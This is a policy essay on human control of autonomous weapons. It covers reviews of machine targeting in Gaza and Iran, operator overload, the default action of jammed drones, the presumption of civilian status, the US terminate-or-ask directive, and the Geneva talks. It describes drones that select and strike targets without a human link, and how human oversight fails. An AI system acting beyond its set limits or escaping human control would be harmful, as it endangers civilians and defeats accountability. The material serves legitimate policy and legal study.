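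### Reviews in Gaza and Iran

The most disputed evidence about real reviews comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, decision-support software that marked people as suspected members of armed groups. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the magazine reported that reviewers often checked only that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

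Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, writes that the military itself told journalists it had not thoroughly vetted Lavender's lists. But that account came from the unnamed officers, and the official statement contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted.

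If the officers' account is right, looking longer at each target would not have been enough, because checking that a target is male can catch a woman whom the software marked by mistake but not a male civilian. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders had decided how much error to accept before a reviewer saw any name.

Humans had authority over the targeting of the school in Minab, but an old record of the building, once correct, had become wrong. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so there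 is no official account of who checked the target or how.

Newsweek also reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The reviews were not necessarily hasty, since twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each target, and planners may have prepared many targets in advance. But even with half an hour, a reviewer relying on an outdated file could still approve the school. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

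### How much can one operator review?

The invented system's novelty detector produced 268 alarms a day, of which 19 were real. Reviewing all 268 at one minute each would take about four and a half hours. If the alarms were spread evenly over 24 hours, they would occupy one person for less than a fifth of the time, but alarms cluster when conditions change. A change of season might bring about 1,500 a day, which would take about 25 hours to review.

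Short bursts of alarms also cause trouble. If drifting smoke set off 60 at once and an operator spent a minute on each, the average delay would be half an hour, by which time a lorry could be 30 kilometres away. Spending 10 seconds on each would clear them all in 10 minutes, but the operator would then have no more time per alarm than the participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment had per decision. Scharre describes a similar overload at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open.

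Hawley also considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant for long while nothing happens. A general who asked his laboratory to study the Patriot accidents described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In the invented system, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 93 per cent of the time, so daily experience would encourage that habit. Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told Gault that people trust systems more when they are tired, stressed or hurried, as soldiers in war usually are.

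### Time, evidence and limits

The group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The rule would exempt time-critical defences, and commanders could waive it if they notified Congress. The group bases the figure partly on a study of drivers. It argues that people cannot form even a minimal picture of a situation in less than about three seconds, and gain little after seven.

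Five seconds would have changed little in the cases above. In the Tornado case, the crew had about a minute according to the British inquiry, though the group says it was less than ten seconds. The captain of the *Vincennes* had several minutes, and even the alleged reviews in Gaza lasted 20 seconds. The exemption might also have covered Patriot and Aegis. The group accepts that people also need training and a display that shows the basis for the machine's recommendation. The rule would be more useful for shifting the burden of proof to the military, which would have to justify any weapon that fires without waiting for a person.

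Independent evidence would address these failures more directly. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best designs prompt people to verify the machine's output for themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The missing evidence was the wider air picture in the Tornado case and a current record of the building's use in the Minab case. Sometimes the evidence is already in the system but hard to see. Crowe, for example, recommended that Aegis show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

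An operator who sees only the weapon's own picture may fail on the same objects as the software. Suppose an operator answers 100 questions, 10 of them about objects like the forest-clearing machine, which might fool a person too. The operator gets 5 of those 10 wrong and 5 of the other 90. The overall error rate is 10 per cent, as assumed in the cost rule, but it is 50 per cent on the objects where the weapon most needs help. Having operators record their own answer before they see the machine's label would at least reveal disagreements, though it would not help when both are wrong.

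Limiting the number of questions per operator protects the time for such checks. If a proper check takes five minutes, one person can do at most 12 an hour, and the commander must decide in advance whether a thirteenth question goes to someone else or the weapon holds fire. With too few questions, operators would get bored again. Airports counter boredom by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. Similar tests, kept separate from live weapons, could give commanders a measured error rate to replace an assumed 10 per cent. Hawley also wants crews to train on difficult cases and stay in the job long enough to become experts, which he says the army's personnel practices prevent.

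Stricter approval also has risks. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that war and so hit no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get such approval, and Hawley attributes the lack of further harm to luck, because there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

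## What should the system do when no human can be reached?

A weapon can consult its operator only over a working link, and an enemy can often cut a radio link by flooding its frequencies with noise. Enemies tend to place jammers near what they want to protect, so a drone is most likely to lose contact where it finds possible targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls jamming the strongest operational case for autonomy, since a drone that depends on its operator goes inert when the link fails. The group also thinks the risk of unintended attacks is highest when the link is down, because nobody can call the weapon back.

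Under the earlier cost rule (100 for a wrongful strike, 5 for a missed target), losing the link raises the expected cost of handling an object that is 95 per cent likely to be a lawful target from 1.48 to 4.75. More awkwardly, the weapon now engages objects with a *p* between 0.952 and 0.989, which it would otherwise have referred to a human, even though the jamming has not made any of them more likely to be a lawful target.

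### Finishing an attack or starting one

Losing the link matters much less if a human has already chosen the target. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish "last mile targeting", which includes completing an attack after the connection fails, from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. They argue that criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another.

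Ukraine used the first type in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the quadcopters could correct their flight paths after losing the signal. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could also pursue a chosen target without a link.

Homing of this kind is easier than recognition because the software only has to find the same object in each new frame, using a picture taken a fraction of a second earlier. Snow or unfamiliar paint matters little, and the operator has already judged what the object is and whether it is a lawful target. But at 100 kilometres an hour, a drone needs 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. In that time a crew might surrender, a bus might pull up alongside, or the software might start tracking a neighbouring vehicle instead.

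A drone that searches for its own target relies entirely on its classifier to tell military targets from civilian objects. If its search area holds 200 civilian objects and no military ones, and the software mislabels one civilian object in 1,000 as military, the chance of at least one false target is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. An operator who picks one vehicle before the link fails has already ruled out the other objects.

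The Department of Defense counts certain missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Human selection then depends on a prediction about where those targets will be.

### V2U and the Bakhmut test

Russia's V2U drone reportedly searches for its own targets. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area before attacking, with sensors and software that work where radio control does not. Ukraine has an interest in how others see Russian weapons, but it probably also examines more of their wreckage than anyone else. Its description covers what the drone can do and does not establish how often Russian crews let it choose a target instead of picking one themselves. The evidence is more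 specific for another Russian drone, which flew without a link to an operator and killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) recounts in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*.

The best-known Ukrainian case is a test near Bakhmut that became public in 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of Aero Center, the company that Matviyuk directs, described it to New Scientist. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), they were instructed to destroy everything they encountered. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found that the losses included "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according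 to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

If the instructions were that broad, the drones did not have to tell soldiers from civilians. Any protection for civilians came from the choice of area, which humans made before launch.

The account comes from one manufacturer, and Small Wars Journal qualifies it with "if true". Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the debate because he wants Ukraine to relax its rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. The date is uncertain too. Tom's Hardware gives 2024, while SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the best-known one around Bakhmut took place in 2023. The tally accounts for about three targets, so several drones may have hit the same truck, or some may have hit nothing. It would also be hard to tell from the air whether a dead soldier had been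 fighting, wounded or trying to surrender.

These also may not have been the first such deaths. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

### What the American directive requires

American policy used to have an explicit rule for lost communications. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to plan for degraded or failed communications. In that case, the weapon could still attack targets that an authorised operator had already chosen, but it could not select and engage new ones.

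In 2023, the Department of Defense dropped the sentence in its 2012 policy that barred semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets after losing communications. Much of that rule survives in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which requires an operator to select the targets even if communications are lost. A drone that starts selecting its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the new wording makes clear that a weapon with such a mode needs review.

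The current directive does not ban a weapon from searching for targets after it loses its link, but it classes a weapon built to do so as autonomous, which means senior officials must usually approve it. They could also approve autonomous weapons under the old version, so the practical change may be small, though designers could find the answer in a single sentence of that version. Under the directive's general terminate-or-ask rule, a jammed weapon that cannot complete an engagement as intended can only terminate. But the directive does not treat a lost link alone as a reason to stop, so a weapon that misidentifies an unfamiliar object with high confidence could continue the engagement.

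### What each default costs

A jammed drone will do something even if no one has planned for it, so people have to choose its default action before launch. It can abort by ending its flight somewhere harmless, return to base, wait for the link to come back, or continue within limits set in advance.

For a comparison using the same penalties, suppose a waiting drone regains its link in time in half of all cases, and an operator who errs 10 per cent of the time then decides whether to fire. In the other half, the drone holds fire. This comparison leaves out the price of the drone.

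| Default action | Cost if target is lawful | Cost if it is not | Average at *p* = 0.95 | Average at *p* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort or return | 5 | 0 | 4.75 | 4.90 |
| Wait, then ask | 3 | 5.25 | 3.11 | 3.05 |
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

Waiting has a higher expected loss than aborting when the target is unlawful, because the operator may wrongly approve the strike. Waiting is still the default with the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 0.72 and about 0.97. Above that range, continuing has a lower expected loss.

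That upper range is the one to distrust. If the software puts *p* at 0.98, but the object is of an unfamiliar type and the true figure is 0.90, continuing has an expected loss of 10 and waiting about 3.2. If the software is right, the expected loss from waiting is only about 1 higher than from continuing. Misplaced caution therefore does much less harm than misplaced confidence, at least for targets where a miss counts as a loss of 5.

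Jamming also affects many drones at once. If 100 drones lose their links and each continues its attack on an object with a *p* of 0.98, the expected number of wrongful strikes is two. A type of object that their shared software misidentifies could lead to many more.

Aborting, returning and waiting also have different practical drawbacks. Aborting loses the drone and may leave live explosives in a field or hand the enemy a copy of the software. Returning saves the drone if it can find its way, but jammers often block satellite navigation as well, and the enemy may follow it to the launch site. Waiting uses up the battery, and hovering beside a jammer that stays on achieves nothing. It is better to withdraw to where the link last worked and send the stored images from there. This delay is acceptable for a fixed target such as a bridge, but a mobile missile launcher may have moved by the time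 the answer arrives.

### Asking before launch

An operator who cannot answer during the flight can still make some decisions beforehand by limiting where and how long the weapon may search, which types of target it may look for and how many it may strike. Scharre notes that the 2012 directive required only a time limit, while the 2023 version adds a geographic one. In his reading, the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography.

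Tight limits on where and when a weapon operates reduce the number of unfamiliar objects it encounters. In the invented system's district, a weapon confined to a tenth of the area for a tenth of the day would encounter about 50 of the 5,000 daily objects, if they are evenly spread. On average, 0.2 of those would be of a new type, instead of 20, and the chance of encountering any would be a little under one in five. Limiting the weapon to one strike would prevent a second mistaken strike, though not the first.

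People can also check a small area before launch, but the result becomes less reliable over time. Suppose an area is empty of civilians when a commander approves the mission, and one group enters every ten hours on average. The chance that a group arrives is about 5 per cent during a 30-minute mission and about 45 per cent during a six-hour mission.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a fuller set of written instructions, the "advance control directive", based on the document in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. It would describe the weapon, the terrain and weather it may work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. A commander would first work through scenarios with lawyers and technical experts in a simulator, slowing fast events to a speed people can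 follow. In flight, the weapon would compare its situation with those scenarios and act as instructed.

Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that advance care directives, which hospitals have used since the 1970s, often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. Patients at least have relatives and doctors who can interpret a directive that doesn't fit the situation, whereas a jammed drone has only its default action. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they can plan for. A torpedo sent to disable a ship is one of the less controversial examples.

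Limits on time, number and area reduce the harm from situations nobody foresaw, because the weapon needs only a clock, a counter and a reliable position to apply them. Written instructions help only if the situation was anticipated and the weapon can recognise it. In one of Devitt's examples, software in fog mistakes every vehicle for a truck. A weapon using that software would apply its instruction for trucks to an ambulance, even if the commander had carefully drafted a separate instruction for ambulances.

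New appearances are the easiest kind of novelty to anticipate. If the developers have not tested the system in snow or fog, a commander can forbid its use in those conditions, and a weather forecast will usually give enough warning. Nobody can write an instruction for a vehicle that nobody knows exists. But a forest-clearing machine that is new to the software may be familiar to local people, and a commander who asks them about forestry work can exclude the wood where it is operating. When the use of a building or vehicle changes, whether an instruction can cover the change depends on how quickly it happens. A commander can allow for a school's new address or an evacuation planned for Tuesday, but can't specify in advance which lorry villagers will board ten minutes before the strike. A ban on attacking lorries would protect them, but it would also spare every army lorry.

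A signed directive would also leave evidence of what the commander knew and which risks they accepted. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is jammed, only what people did before launch remains relevant to liability. The directive would not solve the other problem Castellanos-Jankiewicz raises, that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face prosecution.

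### Creating doubt on purpose

If a weapon stops whenever it is in doubt, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer and some disguised lorries. The Department of Defense guards against an extreme form of this caution in its definition of failure, which specifies that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

An enemy can exploit a weapon that stops when in doubt, but can also exploit one that continues. Decoys can use up its ammunition, and an enemy who understands its errors may be able to provoke an attack on civilians and publicise the result. Creating doubt by jamming also carries risks for the enemy, because transmitting reveals the jammer's position and may disrupt the enemy's own radios.

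Suppose an enemy disguises 60 army lorries as civilian ones, and the weapon can't tell the two apart. Sparing every lorry does 300 units of harm, 5 for each army lorry. Attacking every lorry does 100 units for each civilian one, so sparing them all does less harm if there are more than three civilian lorries in the area. The disguise works because civilian lorries are present, and on a road that civilians still use there will almost certainly be more than three.

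Whether an army can let the system stop depends on how much harm a missed target would do. If the harm from missing a single supply lorry is rated 1 instead of 5, the threshold for engaging rises from 0.952 to 0.990, and the army can usually try again the next day. When a missile is about to hit a crowded ship, a miss may be as bad as a wrongful strike, which lowers the threshold to 0.5. The crew could die if their defence shuts down when jammed.

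## What do the law of war and military rules require in cases of doubt?

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, sets out what people who plan or order an attack must check, what they must presume when they are unsure, and when they must call the attack off. The scale used so far weighs one wrongful strike against a number of missed targets, but the law sets no such ratio for attacks on civilians. States wrote these rules for human soldiers, so lawyers disagree about how the rules apply to a weapon that selects its own targets.

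### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main treaty on these duties is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under its rule of distinction, an object is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The tank at the edge of the wood normally meets both conditions. A tractor normally doesn't, but it might if soldiers were using it to tow a gun.

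Proportionality limits attacks on lawful targets. A commander must not attack a tank if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are practical steps that support both proportionality and the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians. They include verifying the target, choosing a weapon and time that reduce the danger to civilians, and warning them if circumstances permit.

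Target recognition helps with only part of this. The label "military vehicle" is evidence of an object's nature, but it doesn't establish how people are using it today, how many civilians are within range of the blast, or how much the army would gain from the strike. A commander can estimate some of these things before launch if the search area is small and the mission short.

### The presumption of civilian status

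Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) has a narrower rule for objects, covering only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether such an object is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

The rule for objects works well for a tractor half hidden under netting, which is normally civilian and whose current use is uncertain. It works less well for the forest-clearing machine, because to apply the presumption somebody must first recognise the machine as a normally civilian object, and the software cannot do that. An army lorry isn't normally civilian, so Article 52(3) does not protect it when villagers are on board. The villagers are still civilians, so the commander must consider proportionality, and Article 50(1)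 applies if an observer is unsure who the passengers are. These gaps are less serious than they seem, because the attacker still needs grounds for believing that an unidentified object meets the definition of a military objective.

The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers the rule. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and does not override a commander's duty to protect their own troops. In the *Galić* judgment of 2003, on the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable, given the attacker's circumstances and information, to believe that the target was a combatant. Neither test sets a numerical threshold. But at the invented system's threshold of 0.90, even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong about one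 in ten of the objects that only just qualify, and a commander would struggle to argue that no substantial doubt remained about them.

Doubt in the legal sense is also a person's doubt, so a high confidence score from the software does not remove it. When the software gives the forest machine a score of 0.997 for "tank", a commander who has read test reports of similar scores for vehicles missing from the training data still has good reason to doubt the label.

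### Which states accept the presumption

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. They must still respect distinction, proportionality and the duty to verify targets, because states widely accept these as customary law, which binds them without a treaty. There is less agreement on whether customary law includes the presumption. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that doubt calls for careful verification before an attack, which is a weaker requirement than the presumption.

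The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to state that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status, and that no rule stops commanders from acting on the information they have in doubtful cases. A July 2023 revision reversed this position and requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The manual does not directly address how strong that information must be, so a commander might argue that a model's score of 0.95 is enough.

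### Does the law require a machine to ask?

No article of the Protocol mentions a machine consulting a human. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. States commonly take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. According to the Pentagon's manual, these duties fall on people, and the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations.

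On that reading, a weapon that holds fire whenever there is doubt complies with the presumption without asking anyone. In some circumstances, there can still be a duty to ask. Suppose a drone has a working link and a free operator, and the possible target is a parked lorry that will probably still be there in five minutes. Asking is practically possible and could improve verification, so a commander who skipped it would have trouble showing that they had done everything feasible. If the enemy jams the link, asking is no longer feasible, but the presumption still applies and the drone should spare a doubtful target. If the operator would see only the same blurred picture, the duty to verify is better met through another source, such as a second drone or a call to the village.

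Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon. An army that sends a drone without a radio, when it has others that can contact an operator, may therefore have failed to take a feasible precaution before the drone takes off. The usual reply is that armies fight with what they have, and that the law does not oblige them to buy the weapons with the best safeguards. This defence is fair if an army has no alternative, but weaker if it left better-equipped drones in storage.

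Another part of Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The text does not specify to whom this must become apparent. The law accepts that nobody can recall an artillery shell, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two on a place that a person chose. A drone that searches for six hours may record a white flag for which its software has no label, and the image may never reach a person. If "apparent" means apparent to a human, cutting the drone's communications link removes the duty in practice. If the drone's own sensors count, its designers must give it some way to recognise surrender and other changes.

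### The dispute over human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, holds that people must make these legal judgements in the context of each attack. In 2021 it asked states to adopt new binding rules, including limits on the types of target and a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon whose classifier behaves erratically on unfamiliar objects could fall under that ban, unless its users confined it to places where such objects are rare.

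Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, disputes the assumption that humans would do better than machines. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and acts as intended. Psychological research instead describes people who misperceive under stress, fit evidence to their expectations and act out of fear or anger. If a machine would break the law less often than real soldiers do, requiring human control could lead to more civilian deaths. The crew of the *Vincennes* are an example of the human error Heller describes, since they reported a descending fighter while their instruments showed an aircraft climbing.

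Joshua Hughes comes close to the opposite conclusion in a chapter of the 2018 *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*. He examines deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks that modern target recognition depends on. The resulting algorithms do not understand context, and people can barely follow how they reach an answer, so they can appear to work properly when they don't. Hughes accepts that they could comply with the targeting rules in some very narrow circumstances. But he argues that they make it harder for operators, commanders and the lawyers who review new weapons to meet their legal duties. He concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use deep learning to recognise targets unless developers can make it understand context and make it comprehensible to humans.

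Heller is concerned with who performs better, and Hughes largely with what people can know about a weapon before they use it, so both can be partly right. Suppose trials showed that a drone wrongly struck one target in 200 and soldiers one in 50. Heller would have a strong case for using the drone in conditions like those of the trials. In a district full of unfamiliar vehicles, people could no longer rely on the trials for the drone's error rate, and Hughes's objection would apply.

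Part of Hughes's argument is out of date, because models that combine images with language can use some context. But these models are no easier to trace, so his point about commanders and reviewers still mostly holds.

### The American terminate-or-ask clause

Unlike the treaty rules, American policy specifies what the weapon itself must do. The Department of Defense included this requirement in its 2012 directive and reworded it in 2023.

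| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | A timeframe | A timeframe, a geographic area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
| If the weapon cannot complete the engagement within them | "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input" | "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" |
| What training and testing must achieve | "ensure" this behaviour | "provide sufficient confidence" in it |
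| Waiver of senior review in urgent cases | Possible, except for the legal review | Possible, with no stated exception for the legal review |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters most for a weapon whose communications are jammed. A drone that requests input and gets no reply has sought input but not obtained it, so the newer wording clearly prohibits it from continuing. Dropping the word "human" changes nothing, since the Department of Defense defines an operator as a person.

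The newer text sets a looser standard of proof, although "sufficient confidence" is also a more realistic standard for testing. The change to the waiver is more worrying because the waiver provision itself no longer protects legal reviews, though a separate provision still requires the military departments to carry them out. Michael Horowitz, the co-author of the experiments on automation bias, headed the Pentagon office in charge of the policy at the time. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

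In both versions, the clause depends on limits that people have set, and novelty alone does not trigger it. Suppose a commander gives a drone 30 minutes, an area of four square kilometres and a requirement of clear visibility. In the twelfth minute, in sunshine and well inside the area, it encounters the forest machine and scores it 0.997 for "tank". The drone can complete the attack within every limit, so the clause does not require it to stop or ask. If smoke obscures the area instead, the clause applies, even if the object is a familiar type of tank.

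In the directive's text, the commander's intentions qualify the limits. A lawyer might still argue for a broader reading, since the limits must be consistent with those intentions and no commander intends to destroy forestry equipment. But the directive has a separate term, "unintended engagement", for force against people or objects that nobody meant to target. The broader reading would also be hard to build into a weapon, which can check the time and its position but not whether it has mislabeled an object.

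A commander or designer can still set a limit based on novelty, for example by forbidding attacks on any object that the novelty detector flags. The clause would then cover flagged objects, but not novel objects that the detector misses.

Other parts of the 2023 directive address novelty more directly. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime can identify changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use that might contribute to failures. This is a reasonable description of distribution shift. The Pentagon's principles for AI, which the directive repeats, also call for explicit, well-defined uses, testing within those uses, and an ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. These provisions could lead an army to withdraw a weapon when winter comes, but they don't determine what the weapon does about an unfamiliar vehicle 30 seconds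 before impact.

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the department as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that need no such operator.

### The 2026 revision and the Senate bill

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, requires the defense secretary to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No updated version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without releasing it, so outsiders still have to work from the 2023 wording.

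The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This comes closer to addressing novel situations than anything in the terminate-or-ask clause. But it requires the system to keep working in unfamiliar conditions, not to stop or consult an operator when it can't. A revised directive would need to include both requirements.

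Gallego, the senator who wrote to the defense secretary a week later, also warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into harming American troops or an ally's civilians, so that the ally would restrict American access to its bases. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent this and whether it had assigned people to reduce civilian harm from such weapons.

The memorandum also reduces suppliers' power to act as a check. It requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system on which American missions depend. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon had already taken coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against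 using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

Congress could set some limits that the Pentagon can't change on its own. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would write the existing review process into law. Autonomous weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and include ways to intervene or terminate, along with fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. In the draft, the committee repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds "ultimate human responsibility", but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

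The draft's supervision requirement could be stricter than the directive's. A drone built to search for targets where its link is jammed would have difficulty meeting it, unless the final wording allowed supervision to lapse when the link fails. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository might eventually help with rare cases, since one unit's near miss with a forestry machine could become a test image for every other unit. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to judge whether weapons work against enemies that adapt, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

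The committee's approval did not make these provisions law. Both chambers of Congress have to agree on a text, and the president has to sign it, so the provisions can change or be dropped.

### Talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument. Its draft *Rolling text* (2025) described lethal autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does.

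The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says that Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text. Two diplomatic sources also told Le Poidevin of Reuters that both countries had proposed late changes and deletions.

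The deleted passages include references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These may be the most important deletions for novel situations. A commander can formally control a weapon yet be unable to predict how it will treat an unfamiliar vehicle, and a text that requires control but omits predictability does not clearly rule that out. Governments also interpret the reference to human control differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that such references set no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

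By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the Convention, about 55 per cent of its membership. The Convention works by consensus, so a majority cannot open negotiations if any party objects. The legal news service Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at the review conference in Geneva in November. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots used a looser test than the count of 76 and found 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

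The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and wanted the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few real designs would qualify. One criterion was that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started. A drone with a time limit and an abort function would therefore probably fall outside the ban, however badly it handled unfamiliar objects.

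*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a supporter of binding rules, describes how the wording changed on the final night. At about two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

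The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Because the conference decides by consensus, any one state can still block binding rules at the end, as Løvold notes. But the drafting could at least produce agreed language on what human control means when a weapon encounters something unexpected.

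States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the Convention's consensus process. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the discussions had already expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025, where the UN General Assembly can act by majority vote. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions left the consensus process and concluded their own treaties in 1997 and 2008, but neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty.

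## Which targeting uses remain plausibly acceptable?

Most proposals for binding rules would still allow some autonomous weapons. The usual candidate for permission is a weapon that attacks only isolated targets. An isolated target is a military object with no civilians, and no civilian objects that could be mistaken for it, in the area the weapon searches or affects. The standard example is a tank in an empty desert.

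### The argument for isolated targets

A weapon that searches an empty place encounters few objects, and therefore few novel ones. If the target is military by nature, its use seldom changes. If the target also has a stable signature, meaning a shape, signal or movement that stays much the same, the training data are more likely to cover it. If the software makes a mistake in an empty place, few people are close enough to be hurt.

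Suppose a drone that can strike once per mission searches two areas, neither of which contains a military target. Its software mistakes one civilian object in 1,000 for a tank. One area is part of a town with 200 civilian objects, and the other is a stretch of desert with two. Over 100 missions in each area, the drone would make about 18 mistaken strikes in the town and 0.2 in the desert. If four people are near each object in the town and one is near each object in the desert, those strikes would endanger about 72 people in the town and 0.2 in the desert.

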